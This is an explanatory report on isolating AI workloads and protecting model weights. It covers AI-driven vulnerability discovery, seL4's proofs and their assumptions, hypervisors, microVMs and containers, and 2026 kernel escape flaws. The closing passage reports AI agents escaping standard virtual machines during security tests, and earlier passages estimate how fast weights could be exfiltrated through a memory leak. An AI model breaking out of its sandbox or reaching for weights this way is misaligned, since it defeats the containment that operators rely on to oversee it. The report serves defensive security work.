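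Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. curl received slightly more than one security report a day in May and about ten a day in late October. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) explained that reports are easy to generate but take maintainers hours or days to assess. The fix is usually quick. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to submit all but the most serious reports in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) attributed this change entirely to the number of reports. Outsiders can now help, but attackers can also read about minor flaws before a fix exists.

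A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifier of a known Linux flaw and the change that fixed it, and the model built a working exploit without human help. A harder exploit, which combined several flaws, took under a day and cost under $2,000. The researchers therefore advise operators to install security updates much faster, and automatically where possible.

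Patching quickly has its own risks. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The US government said there was no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions, and that organisations' rush to patch flaws uncovered by AI can itself cause glitches.

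Experts in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) considered the rush to patch a likely major factor in these outages, though the causes were still unclear. Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One security executive said that emergency patches often go into kernels and network components within hours, without full testing, even though everything else depends on those components.

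Operators could reduce the load by patching only the vulnerabilities that attackers are likely to use. Of the 100,000 made public in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. But nobody knows in advance which ones they will be, and the share could grow if exploits become easier to develop.

A small TCB helps more predictably here, because an operator does not have to patch code that is not on the machine or test how the patch affects everything else. The remaining patches still need care, since a faulty hypervisor update can take down every guest above it. When AWS published its Firecracker fix in April, operators who had left the optional feature off were not exposed and could test the new version before installing it.

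## What does a microkernel remove from the trusted base, and what does its proof establish?

A microkernel takes drivers, file systems and networking out of the privileged code that every program on a machine depends on. The code that remains can be small enough for a formal proof, and seL4, with 10,000 to 12,000 lines, was the first kernel to have one. The proof shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes, but only for certain processors and settings. At the end of 2026 it did not cover virtual machines on x86-64, the Intel and AMD design that most servers use.

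### The minimality principle

Microkernel designers follow the minimality principle, which excludes from the kernel any function that could run in unprivileged mode. Heiser traces the principle to a 1995 paper by Jochen Liedtke. A file system stays outside the kernel because it needs only permission to request data from a disk driver. The kernel must keep control of the processor's memory tables because a program that could rewrite them could read anything on the machine.

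This leaves seL4 with very few jobs. It runs threads, controls which memory each program can reach, lets programs call and signal each other, limits their processor time, and passes on hardware errors and interrupts (signals from devices). It has no file system, no networking and almost no drivers of its own.

seL4 does not even decide how to share out memory. At start-up it hands all the free memory to the first program, which divides it among the others. A program that wants a new thread has to give the kernel some of its own memory to hold the thread's records. The kernel therefore cannot run out of memory, and a hostile program cannot use up anyone else's by flooding the kernel with requests.

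### One packet through two systems

LionsOS is an operating system built on seL4 by Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney research group that created seL4. In *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?*, Heiser (2025) traced a network packet through LionsOS and through Linux. The table shows which code is privileged when a server receives a packet and sends a reply.

| Step | Linux | LionsOS |
|---|---|---|
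| The network card signals that a packet has arrived | Kernel (privileged) | seL4 passes the signal to the driver (privileged) |
| The driver collects the packet | Kernel (privileged) | Driver process (unprivileged) |
| Something works out which program should get it | Kernel (privileged) | "Virtualiser" process (unprivileged) |
| The data reaches that program's memory | Kernel (privileged) | Copying process (unprivileged) |
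| Protocol code interprets the packet | Kernel (privileged) | Library inside the receiving program (unprivileged) |
| The program writes a reply | Program (unprivileged) | Program (unprivileged) |
| The reply goes to the card | Kernel (privileged) | Second virtualiser, then the driver (unprivileged) |
| Switches between processes, including idling | 2 | 15 |

seL4 runs with full privilege at each of the 15 switches, but only to pass control or a signal. The packet itself stays in memory that the components share.

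The network components that programs share in LionsOS total fewer than 1,000 lines, compared with about a million in Linux's networking code. In LionsOS, an attacker who exploits an error in protocol code, like Linux's TCP flaw of October 2026, gets only the powers of the program that received the packet. But if that is the inference program, those powers include access to the weights.

### Capabilities

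Splitting a system into components achieves little if every component can open any file or contact any other component. seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are tokens that each identify one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and specify what the holder may do with it. The kernel stores the tokens, so programs cannot forge them. A program can give another program a capability with the same or fewer rights and revoke it later.

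Most operating systems use access-control lists instead, which record what each user or program may do. This can create a "confused deputy". Suppose a reporting service can write to any file and lets users choose where to save a report. If a user who has no access to the model weights names the weights file, the service overwrites it, because the system checks the service's rights and not the user's. With capabilities, the user would have to give the service a capability for the weights file, which this user does not have.

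A LionsOS network driver needs capabilities for its card's control registers and interrupt, and for the queues it shares with neighbouring components. An attacker who takes over the driver can disrupt the network but has no capability for the memory of unrelated programs.

A hijacked driver could still undermine this protection by misdirecting its network card, which reads and writes main memory directly (direct memory access, or DMA). An IOMMU prevents this if set up correctly. The proof assumes that devices behave correctly, so the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that the proof applies to a system with DMA only if somebody also verifies the drivers.

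seL4 contains a faulty VMM in the same way. Each virtual machine has its own VMM, which runs as an unprivileged program with capabilities for that machine's resources. Neutrality and Trustworthy Systems' *x86-64 VMM for seL4*, a security analysis for a project to build such a VMM, therefore distinguishes two TCBs. The system TCB contains everything that could compromise the whole machine: the hardware and its firmware, seL4, the program that hands out capabilities at start-up and, on x86-64, the compiler. The VMM is only in the TCB of its own guest. An attacker who breaks out of a guest into its VMM still cannot reach the other guests.

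This containment requires an IOMMU to restrict any device that the guest controls directly. It also requires the kernel to limit the VMM's processor time, so that a hijacked VMM cannot starve the rest of the system. An seL4 extension provides such limits and can, for example, allow a driver 2 microseconds in every 10. The VMMs share code, so an attacker with access to several guests could use the same flaw in each.

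### What the proofs show

The central proof is of functional correctness. The specification describes what the kernel must do in response to every request, and the proof shows that the C code can never do anything else. This rules out buffer overflows, crashes from invalid memory addresses and many other common errors. It also lets researchers reason about the specification instead of the code, which is much longer and messier. The team finished this proof on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*.

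However, a compiler must translate the C code before the processor can run it, and the usual one, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably many bugs. In July 2026, for example, seL4's developers had to fix a problem caused when GCC 14.2 mistranslated one of seL4's calls on RISC-V, an open processor design. Proving GCC correct would be a huge job, so separate tools check the compiled kernel against the C code instead. This takes the compiler out of the TCB on the processors that the tools support.

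A kernel could also follow a bad specification perfectly. Researchers therefore proved that the specification enforces three security properties:

- Integrity: a program cannot change data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with another's access to resources.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn information from another without authorisation.

These properties also hold for the C code because it matches the specification. Where the compiled program matches the C code, they hold for what the processor runs.

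They also depend on how the designer sets up the system. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that integrity requires the designer not to give isolated components write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between groups of programs that take turns on the processor under a fixed schedule, but not between every pair of threads. The first confidentiality proof had stricter conditions, under which few practical servers could run. According to NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation that then employed the team, these included disabling DMA and preventing devices from delivering interrupts.

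Heiser says verification takes the kernel out of the TCB, since people then have to trust only the mathematics, the assumptions and the hardware. Under the Orange Book definition, the kernel stays in the TCB because a kernel failure would still break the security policy, though the proof makes the kernel much more trustworthy.

The proof does not make the programs above the kernel trustworthy. If a designer gives a logging program capabilities to read the weights and use the network, seL4 will correctly allow that program to send the weights out. On some configurations, a verified start-up program can set up the capabilities as a written description requires, but someone still has to write the right description.

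### Why nobody does this for Linux

The first functional correctness proof took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools. It needed 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, about 24 lines of proof per line of code. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser argues that verification cost no more than traditional methods for producing highly reliable code, which offer no guarantees, but concedes that it only makes sense for software that many systems can reuse.

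Larger kernels would take far more effort to verify. The effort grows with the square of the specification's size, partly because researchers have to prove that every operation preserves each of many properties. A kernel with 10 operations and 10 such properties requires 100 of these proofs, and one with 20 of each requires 400.

Dividing the software into modules reduces the proof effort. If a specification of size *n* takes effort proportional to *n*², then *k* modules of equal size take effort proportional to *k* × (*n*/*k*)², which is *n*²/*k*. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, because describing how the modules interact makes the total specification longer.

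The trimmed web-server version of Linux described earlier had about 900,000 lines, roughly 106 times as many as the first seL4 proof covered. If its specification were also 106 times as large, the proof would take about 120,000 person-years. Splitting the kernel into 100 perfectly independent modules would reduce this to about 1,200 person-years, still more than 100 times the effort of the seL4 proof.

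These estimates assume that people write most of the proof by hand, but AI is changing that. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, argues in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to using formal methods.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs rest on a list of assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation publishes:

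- About 340 lines of assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into the right initial state.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices with direct access to memory do not misuse it.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.
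- The program that checks the proof, Isabelle/HOL, does so correctly.

The Foundation considers the list an advantage because people can concentrate on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines. The assembly and start-up code total about 1,540 lines, which people review by hand. The part of the proof that covers the kernel's own use of memory relies more on human judgement than the rest, because researchers had to work out which conditions keep that use safe, and the proof checker cannot detect whether they missed one.

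The Foundation knows that the assumption about leaks is false. The hardware model leaves out time, so the proof cannot rule out a program obtaining a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. Software cannot always prevent such leaks. Sison (2026) describes earlier tests that found x86 and Arm processors had no instruction for clearing some of the internal state that one program leaves behind for the next. Trustworthy Systems is developing protection against timing leaks and a proof that it works.

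### What went wrong in the unproved parts

By the seL4 Foundation's own count, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. Independent researchers found something similar in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. They tested it on random programs for about six years of processor time, and its proved parts showed none of the kind of translation errors they found in every other compiler they tested.

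Code outside the proofs has a less impressive record. The Foundation acknowledges defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), from July, fixed three security flaws:

- On 32-bit Arm processors, a flaw in cache management could let a program with enough capabilities crash the kernel. Systems built with the project's two standard frameworks do not give components those capabilities.
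- On Arm processors in hypervisor mode, a flaw in switching between virtual processors could let one guest's kernel corrupt a value belonging to another.
- On x86-64, a hostile guest and a hostile VMM working together could run code inside the kernel.

The two Arm flaws affected verified configurations too, because they were in code that the proofs assume to be correct. The x86-64 flaw was in an unverified configuration, but it defeated the main argument for running VMMs without privilege, because an attacker who broke out of a guest into its VMM could then have taken over the machine. The flaw was in three successive versions. An earlier flaw that could crash the kernel, also in x86 virtualisation, had persisted from version 4 to version 13, until an engineer at Neutrality found it (the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025)).

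Later in 2026, version 17 fixed another group of problems, some of which Anthropic had reported. All the fixes the seL4 Foundation describes are to unverified configurations or to code outside the scope of the proofs, which is what one would expect if the proofs work. People who use seL4 in an unverified configuration therefore have to keep patching it like any other kernel.

### Where the proofs stand at the end of 2026

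In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. The table combines that result with the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Security properties | Compiled program matches C code | Includes virtual machines |
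|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| x86-64 | Yes | No | No | No |

Trustworthy Systems reports the compiled-program result for RISC-V, though the Foundation's list of configurations leaves it out.

Only 64-bit Arm combines virtual machines with proved security properties. To prove these properties, Proofcraft had to develop new techniques for virtual processors, whose contents can remain in the hardware after the kernel switches to another program.

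None of the proofs covers an IOMMU or more than one processor core. The proof of the extension that limits processor time is complete only for functional correctness on RISC-V. These gaps matter because containing a VMM depends on both an IOMMU and a limit on processor time.

seL4's developers now disagree with the design of its existing multicore version, which has one kernel for all of a server's cores and lets only one core at a time work inside it. Researchers at UNSW found that this locking can add about 50% overhead to critical operations. They favour a multikernel, which runs an independent copy of seL4 on each core and needs no such lock. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the multikernel proofs for completion in the third quarter of 2028, about when the SL5 Task Force wants AI labs to have the option of its highest security level.

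### Use in aircraft and cars

seL4 has protected autonomous aircraft for years in projects for DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone that ran seL4, and nobody managed to compromise the system. That is encouraging, but as Anderson warned, a failed attack does not prove a system secure.

The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, beginning with the ONVO L60. seL4 is also used in an air-to-ground communication system and in national security systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre began studying seL4 in 2016 and has since worked on several products based on it. Most of these systems do a fixed job on hardware chosen in advance, which suits seL4 much better than a general-purpose server does.

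### Is it too slow?

The usual objection to microkernels is that all the switching between components takes too long. Heiser estimates the cost as follows:

1. Take a high rate of system calls, 61,000 a second, from Chen and colleagues' work on HongMeng.
2. Assume that each call needs two round trips between programs, at about 1,000 processor cycles per trip. That comes to 122 million cycles a second.
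3. A core running at 3 GHz has 3 billion cycles a second, so the switching takes about 4% of one core, or 1% of a processor with four cores.
4. If Linux would keep that processor 25% busy, the microkernel raises the load to 26%. The relative cost is 4%.

The estimate depends on a fast kernel. In tests on an Intel processor, a round trip took 986 cycles on seL4, including 790 for the hardware alone, and 8,157 on Google's microkernel Zircon. At Zircon's speed, the same calculation gives an overhead of about 33%.

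Networking is a harder test because, by Heiser's estimate, LionsOS makes about 12 more context switches per packet than Linux. At 500 cycles each, these would take 17% of a 3 GHz core on a fully loaded connection of one gigabit per second. But when Heiser's group measured both systems on a small Arm board, Linux used between 1.8 and 3.5 times as much processor time per byte as LionsOS. This is partly because, under load, each LionsOS component handles all the packets in its queue before it signals the next, so a single switch serves several packets, and partly because LionsOS runs less code.

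These measurements come from the system's developers and involve a simple task, returning packets to their sender. Strict isolation did slow HongMeng down, but HongMeng has to run Linux applications, while LionsOS has a fixed set of components designed for one purpose. Heiser accepts that a system that starts and stops programs freely will have more overhead, and says the real test is Linux's operation for duplicating a running program.

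### Missing drivers and scarce expertise

An organisation that adopts seL4 has to find or write everything the kernel leaves out. For seL4's first ten years or so, this took rare expertise. Heiser says most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several UNSW graduates.

LionsOS is meant to make this easier. Its designers fix the components and the permitted connections between them in advance, so developers do not have to manage capabilities. Each component does one job, and most have fewer than 500 lines of code. A second-year student wrote the Ethernet driver for one common Arm chip in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. The code is shorter partly because it is less flexible. When a use needs a different policy, the developer swaps in another component.

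Small components are also easier to verify, because seL4 isolates them and researchers can check each one separately. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027. The software company Galois has already verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C for a deployed seL4 system. Its engineers had to reconstruct the device's behaviour from the manufacturer's datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW warns in the seL4 Foundation's programme that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. A proof based on a wrong datasheet would not guarantee that the driver works with the real device.

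Like HongMeng, LionsOS can also reuse Linux drivers. It runs each one unmodified inside a virtual machine. The driver then depends on a whole Linux kernel, but its faults cannot spread to the rest of the system if the IOMMU is set up correctly. An AI server could run its GPU driver this way. That would keep a faulty driver away from encryption keys and logs held elsewhere, but not from the weights that pass through it to the GPU.

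### Hypervisors for servers

Server hypervisors built on seL4 can run ordinary guest systems on x86-64, but no proofs cover virtualisation on that architecture. In August 2026, Trustworthy Systems released a library for building virtual machine monitors that can run Linux on x86-64, along with tools that support IOMMUs and multiple cores (Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2026)). One of its engineers, Bill Nguyen, also got Windows to start in a virtual machine on seL4.

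The most ambitious project is Atoll, a hypervisor for cloud servers from the Swiss company Neutrality, where Heiser is chief scientific officer. It is meant to let customers share a server as safely as if each had their own. Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025), a conference talk, lists four threats Atoll should withstand: a guest that breaks out of its virtual machine, a guest that attacks another guest, compromised storage, and compromised management software. The company planned a working demonstrator by the end of 2025 and several industrial pilots in 2026.

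Neutrality describes Atoll as formally verified and says it extends seL4's proof to prove mathematically that customers are isolated from each other. Since the public seL4 proofs do not cover virtual machines on x86-64, that claim depends on Neutrality's own additional proofs. The 2025 talk, which was mostly about the difficulty of server hardware, presented neither those proofs nor any performance results.

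For example, many network cards can appear as several separate cards, so each guest gets its own. This avoids a driver that handles every guest's traffic, but the card and the IOMMU then have to keep the guests apart. Neutrality concluded that "seL4 is not the (only) root of trust", because isolation also depends on those devices and on the firmware.

Even starting seL4 on a server is awkward. On x86, its start-up code requires an older processor mode than the one modern server firmware leaves the processor in. On Arm, developers must supply the memory layout when they compile seL4, but an Arm server only provides it when it starts. Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality has proposed moving this work into a separate program that runs before the kernel. The kernel would then have less unverified start-up code, but the new program would be part of the TCB.

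Cloud services also have to create and remove isolated environments constantly, while most seL4 systems have a fixed set of components. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW is using a prototype called Carrels to test whether seL4 can handle this. Carrels runs small services in containers built from LionsOS components, and each container can start, stop or move while the system runs. Preliminary results show low overhead.

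## How do hypervisors isolate workloads, and how much code must be trusted for it?

A hypervisor isolates a workload by giving it its own kernel and setting up the processor so that this kernel can reach only its own share of memory. The privileged code that must be trusted for this ranges from about 14,000 lines in NOVA to about 25 million in a Linux host. Vendors sometimes quote a much smaller figure for Linux hosts because they count only the hypervisor or the VMM, not the rest of the kernel.

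### How the hardware confines a guest

Processors with hardware virtualisation have a guest mode alongside the ordinary host mode. The guest's kernel has full privilege within guest mode, but the hypervisor, which runs in host mode, decides how far that privilege reaches. On Linux servers the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel, and the VMM is an ordinary process such as QEMU or Firecracker. They run a guest as follows:

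1. The VMM asks KVM for a virtual machine and sets aside some of the host's memory for it.
2. KVM fills in a second set of page tables, the tables that translate addresses into locations in memory. The guest kernel controls the first set, which leads to what the guest treats as physical memory. The second set translates those locations into real ones, and the guest cannot change it.
3. KVM switches the processor to guest mode, and the guest's code runs directly on the processor.
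4. The processor applies both translations to the guest's memory accesses. If the second set has no entry for a location, the guest cannot reach it, even with full control of its own kernel.
5. When the guest does something that the hypervisor has reserved, such as using certain virtual devices, the processor stops the guest and returns to host mode. This is called an exit.
6. KVM handles the exit itself or passes it to the VMM, and then resumes the guest.

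The second set of page tables does not restrict which memory physical devices can access, so the hypervisor also relies on the IOMMU. If it assigns a GPU to one guest, it must set the IOMMU to confine the GPU to that guest's memory. Otherwise, the guest could use the GPU to read memory outside its own.

### Why virtual devices are the usual weak point

The processor checks every memory access in the same simple way, but a virtual device is software that has to interpret whatever the guest sends. When a guest saves a file to its virtual disk, the guest's kernel places a request in memory shared with the VMM, giving the data's location, its length and its destination on the disk. The VMM has to check each of these numbers before it acts. If it misses a case, a hostile guest may be able to make it read or write the VMM's own memory on the host.

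More devices require more of this checking. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* why Amazon replaced QEMU, which can imitate more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code. The replacement, Firecracker, offers network cards, disks, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller, and has about 50,000 lines of Rust. The code for its disk is about 1,400 lines long, and the code for its serial port is about 250.

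Amazon's engineers built Firecracker from a VMM that Google had written for Chrome OS, removing much of it, including the GPU and USB devices. Firecracker as they describe it is therefore better suited to running code written by AI agents than to inference on a GPU.

They also gave guests virtual disks instead of shared folders. File-system code is large and complicated, and with a virtual disk the guest's own kernel interprets the files. The host only reads and writes numbered blocks, so much of its file-system code stays out of the guest's reach.

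Firecracker runs as a separate process for each virtual machine, inside a restricted environment that allowed only 24 system calls in 2020, while QEMU can need up to 270. An attacker who takes over Firecracker, perhaps through a flaw like the one AWS fixed in April 2026, would still need a second flaw to take over the host, and would have few system calls available to exploit one.

### Why containers are weaker

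A container's programs make system calls directly to the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw can be enough for a program to escape the container. In June 2026, AlmaLinux (2026), a Linux distributor, warned of a flaw in networking code that let an ordinary user inside a container gain administrator rights on the host.

Containers that share a kernel also share its cached files. E2B points out that Linux keeps one in-memory copy of each recently read file for the whole machine. An attacker who used the Copy Fail flaw to tamper with a file from inside one container could therefore affect other containers on the same host.

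In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run of its automated system had confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let a local user gain greater privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. A container's restrictions may block some of these flaws. In a virtual machine, an attacker who exploited one in the guest's kernel would control only that guest.

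Operators can forbid system calls that a container does not need, but they risk breaking its software. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224 different calls, though a trivial program needs only 15. A virtual machine avoids this trade-off because the guest's kernel can offer every feature without exposing the same feature in the host's kernel.

gVisor, which Google developed, is a compromise. It puts an unprivileged program, written in Go, between the container and the host. This program does much of a kernel's work and answers many of the container's system calls itself, so it needs fewer from the host.

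Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured the difference by running a short Python data-analysis script 100 times in each of five sandboxes. They recorded how many different system calls reached the host's kernel and whether a filter limited the calls the isolating software could make.

| Sandbox | How it isolates code | Different calls observed | Calls the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona | Container | 62 | No filter |
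| gVisor | Kernel in an unprivileged program | 41 | 84 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 25 | No filter |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 55 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads; number not reported |

The filter matters more than the system calls observed in the test, because an attacker may try calls that the data-analysis script did not make. microsandbox used fewer calls than gVisor in the test, but an attacker who took over its VMM could attempt any call that Linux offers.

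### Five systems compared

The table combines counts from Murray and colleagues for Xen, Agache and colleagues for KVM, QEMU and Firecracker, and Steinberg for NOVA and Linux.

| System | Isolating core | VMM or management software | Other privileged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xen with Dom0 (2008) | 101,000 | About 1.1 million | Dom0's Linux kernel: 1.5 million, plus up to 2.4 million in drivers |
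| KVM with QEMU | 120,000 | Over 1.4 million | The rest of Linux: about 25 million |
| KVM with Firecracker | 120,000 | About 50,000 | The rest of Linux: about 25 million |
| gVisor | The unprivileged kernel program (no count) | Included in the core | Linux: about 25 million |
| NOVA | 13,996 on Intel-type processors, 11,008 on Arm | An unprivileged VMM for each guest (no count) | None; drivers are unprivileged |

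The code counts come from different years. The Linux count includes drivers for hardware the machine doesn't have, and the NOVA count leaves out the VMM and shared drivers that a guest relies on. But on NOVA, as on seL4, an attacker who escapes from a guest into an unprivileged VMM has not yet reached other guests.

How much a small VMM reduces the trusted code depends on which code is counted. Firecracker has 96% fewer lines than QEMU. If KVM is included, the total falls by 89%, from about 1.52 million lines to 170,000. If the whole host kernel is included, it falls by 5%, from about 26.4 million to 25.05 million.

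Unikraft, which sells microVMs, puts the TCB of a virtual machine at about 250,000 lines and that of a container at about 40 million in *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*. The container figure includes the host's entire kernel, while the virtual machine figure includes only the hypervisor. But KVM runs inside that same kernel, where nothing protects it from a faulty driver or networking function. A KVM virtual machine's TCB therefore includes the kernel too, and the smaller figure is only a rough guide to how much code a guest can attack directly.

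Agache and colleagues acknowledged that Firecracker "inherits a larger trusted compute base" because it relies on Linux for networking, scheduling and memory management. They accepted this because good schedulers can take decades to write and Amazon's staff already knew how to run Linux.

### Splitting Xen's control domain

Murray and colleagues tried to remove this kind of surrounding software from Xen. Xen's management virtual machine, Dom0, had access to every guest's memory, mainly because it built new virtual machines and had to write to their memory. Murray and colleagues moved that job to a small virtual machine called DomB:

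1. The management tools in Dom0 ask DomB to build a virtual machine and name the files that contain its kernel.
2. DomB has no file system or disk drivers, so it asks Dom0 for the contents of those files.
3. DomB copies the kernel into the new machine's memory, sets up its page tables and starts it.
4. Programs in Dom0 no longer have access to the operations that read or change a guest's memory.

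Dom0 could still supply a tampered kernel. In the full design, DomB records a cryptographic fingerprint of the kernel before starting it, so that the guest's owner can detect the tampering.

Murray and colleagues considered three places to make the split and chose the one that put the most code in DomB. The smallest version of DomB would have given Dom0 two very powerful operations, and checking every use of them would have taken code nearly as complicated as the code left out of DomB. The version they chose gives Dom0 a single function that builds a whole virtual machine.

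The split removed about 1.1 million lines from the TCB, mostly a C library and the Python interpreter that ran the management tools, while DomB added about 9,700. Dom0's kernel had to stay in the TCB because it controlled devices that could read and write any part of memory, and IOMMUs were not yet common. With every driver included, the TCB fell from about 5.1 million lines to 4.0 million, or by about a fifth.

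The split made a bigger difference to who could change the TCB. Previously, an administrator could wait until a guest had decrypted its data and then start a program in Dom0 to read it. After the split, running another program no longer enlarged the TCB, so a measurement taken at start-up remained meaningful. Guests still had to encrypt their files and network traffic because both passed through Dom0, and an administrator could still shut guests down.

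With an IOMMU to confine the devices, Dom0's kernel could also be removed from the TCB. That would leave about 111,000 lines, about 2% of the original total, plus the code that controls the IOMMU. Most of the reduction depends on hardware that the team did not have.

### PwnEscape

PwnEscape, a Linux flaw disclosed in October 2026, shows why the host kernel should be counted as trusted code. A researcher found it in a contest run by Vercel, which sells sandboxes for code written by AI agents. Vercel (2026) had offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of the sandbox.

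Vercel gives each customer's code its own Firecracker microVM and guest kernel. The code also runs in a container inside the microVM, but Vercel does not rely on the container for security. It assumes the customer's code is hostile and controls the guest kernel. A firewall on the host limits where the code can connect, because an agent with an open network path does not need to break out of the microVM.

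The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported that the flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles packets guests send, and not in Firecracker or Vercel's configuration. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found it with an AI system whose main model was GPT-5.6 Sol. People directed the system and checked its findings.

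Yibelo demonstrated three consequences, but only one of them on Vercel's live service:

| Consequence | Where Yibelo demonstrated it |
|---|---|
| A guest reads some of the host's memory, about 32 bytes per packet | Vercel's production sandboxes |
| A guest crashes the host, along with every sandbox on it | Only on the researcher's own machines |
| A guest gains administrator control of the host | Only on the researcher's own machines |

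Vercel confirmed the leak and said that no contest report had shown anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. Nobody has reported a real attack using the flaw. In November, pwn.ai demonstrated an escape from Firecracker that used PwnEscape to run code with administrator rights on the host, according to OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026, in Russian).

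At 32 bytes per packet, copying one terabyte of model weights would take about 31 billion packets, or three and a half days at 100,000 packets a second. A 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long, so one packet could in principle carry a whole key. Firecracker can limit how many packets a guest sends per second, which would slow the theft of weights much more than the theft of a key.

The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. They classed it as local because an attacker must already be running code inside a guest. That requirement is a real obstacle on a company's private server, but a sandbox provider lets every customer run code inside a guest.

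The fix, a single kernel change by Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat, adds a packet check at five places in the networking code. It is deliberately partial, and Tsirkin called it "a defence in depth measure". Firecracker's developers could not have fixed the flaw in Firecracker itself, because the faulty code was in the kernel.

PwnEscape also weakens an argument for relying on Linux. Agache and colleagues cited the finding from *Lock-in-Pop* that heavily used kernel code contains few of the known bugs, and said that a VMM mostly uses such code. But that finding was based on people doing ordinary work. A hostile guest can send packets that ordinary software never would, so even heavily used networking code may contain errors that nobody has triggered.

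### The KVM flaws of 2026

Other flaws in 2026 were in KVM itself. AlmaLinux's July security update, *ALSA-2026:36957* (2026), fixed two memory errors in KVM's shadow paging, which manages a guest's page tables in software. Lukoshko (2026) reports in *Januscape and Bad Epoll* that one of them, Januscape, affected all three of AlmaLinux's main releases.

In November, a flaw was disclosed in KVM's support for nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. It affected only AMD-based hosts with that feature enabled. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported that Terra Security researchers had used it on the cloud provider DigitalOcean to read about 127 GB of a server's memory from their own virtual machine. That much memory could hold the weights of a model with about 63 billion parameters, at two bytes each.

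The researchers also changed the host kernel's memory, but only on a server of their own with no other customers. DigitalOcean patched its servers while they were running, and other operators could install a fixed kernel or turn off nested virtualisation. As with PwnEscape, there were no reports of real attacks.

The Linux kernel's vulnerability team rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10, and DigitalOcean treated it as critical. Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6, assuming that an attacker could only disrupt service. That assumption is hard to reconcile with what the researchers did on DigitalOcean.

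The researchers traced the error to a 2022 fix for another flaw in nested virtualisation. The error went unnoticed for nearly four years in code that every guest on an affected host depended on. Many cloud providers were unaffected because they had not enabled nested virtualisation on AMD hosts. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Arrakis let programs in its guests use KVM by default, though few agents need to start their own virtual machines.

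These flaws suggest that virtual devices are not the only weak point. The faulty KVM code managed the page tables that are supposed to confine the guest, so having fewer virtual devices would not have fixed it. PwnEscape is closer to the usual pattern, since the guest reached the flaw by sending packets through its virtual network card. But the flaw was in the host's kernel, outside the part of the virtual device that Firecracker provides.

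### What a small VMM buys

A small VMM has far fewer flaws in the code that a guest could attack first. At the earlier illustrative rate of 10 to 30 exploitable flaws per million lines, QEMU would have 14 to 42 and Firecracker 0.5 to 1.5. Firecracker would have fewer still if Rust prevents most memory errors. A small VMM also needs fewer system calls, so an attacker who takes it over has fewer ways to attack the host.

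These are large improvements over a container or an ordinary virtual machine. Dinaburg (2026) reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, an August post for the security company Trail of Bits, that an AI agent had escaped three times from a standard virtual machine based on KVM and QEMU. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reported that Firecracker "provided some containment" in the tests, but that vulnerabilities remained.

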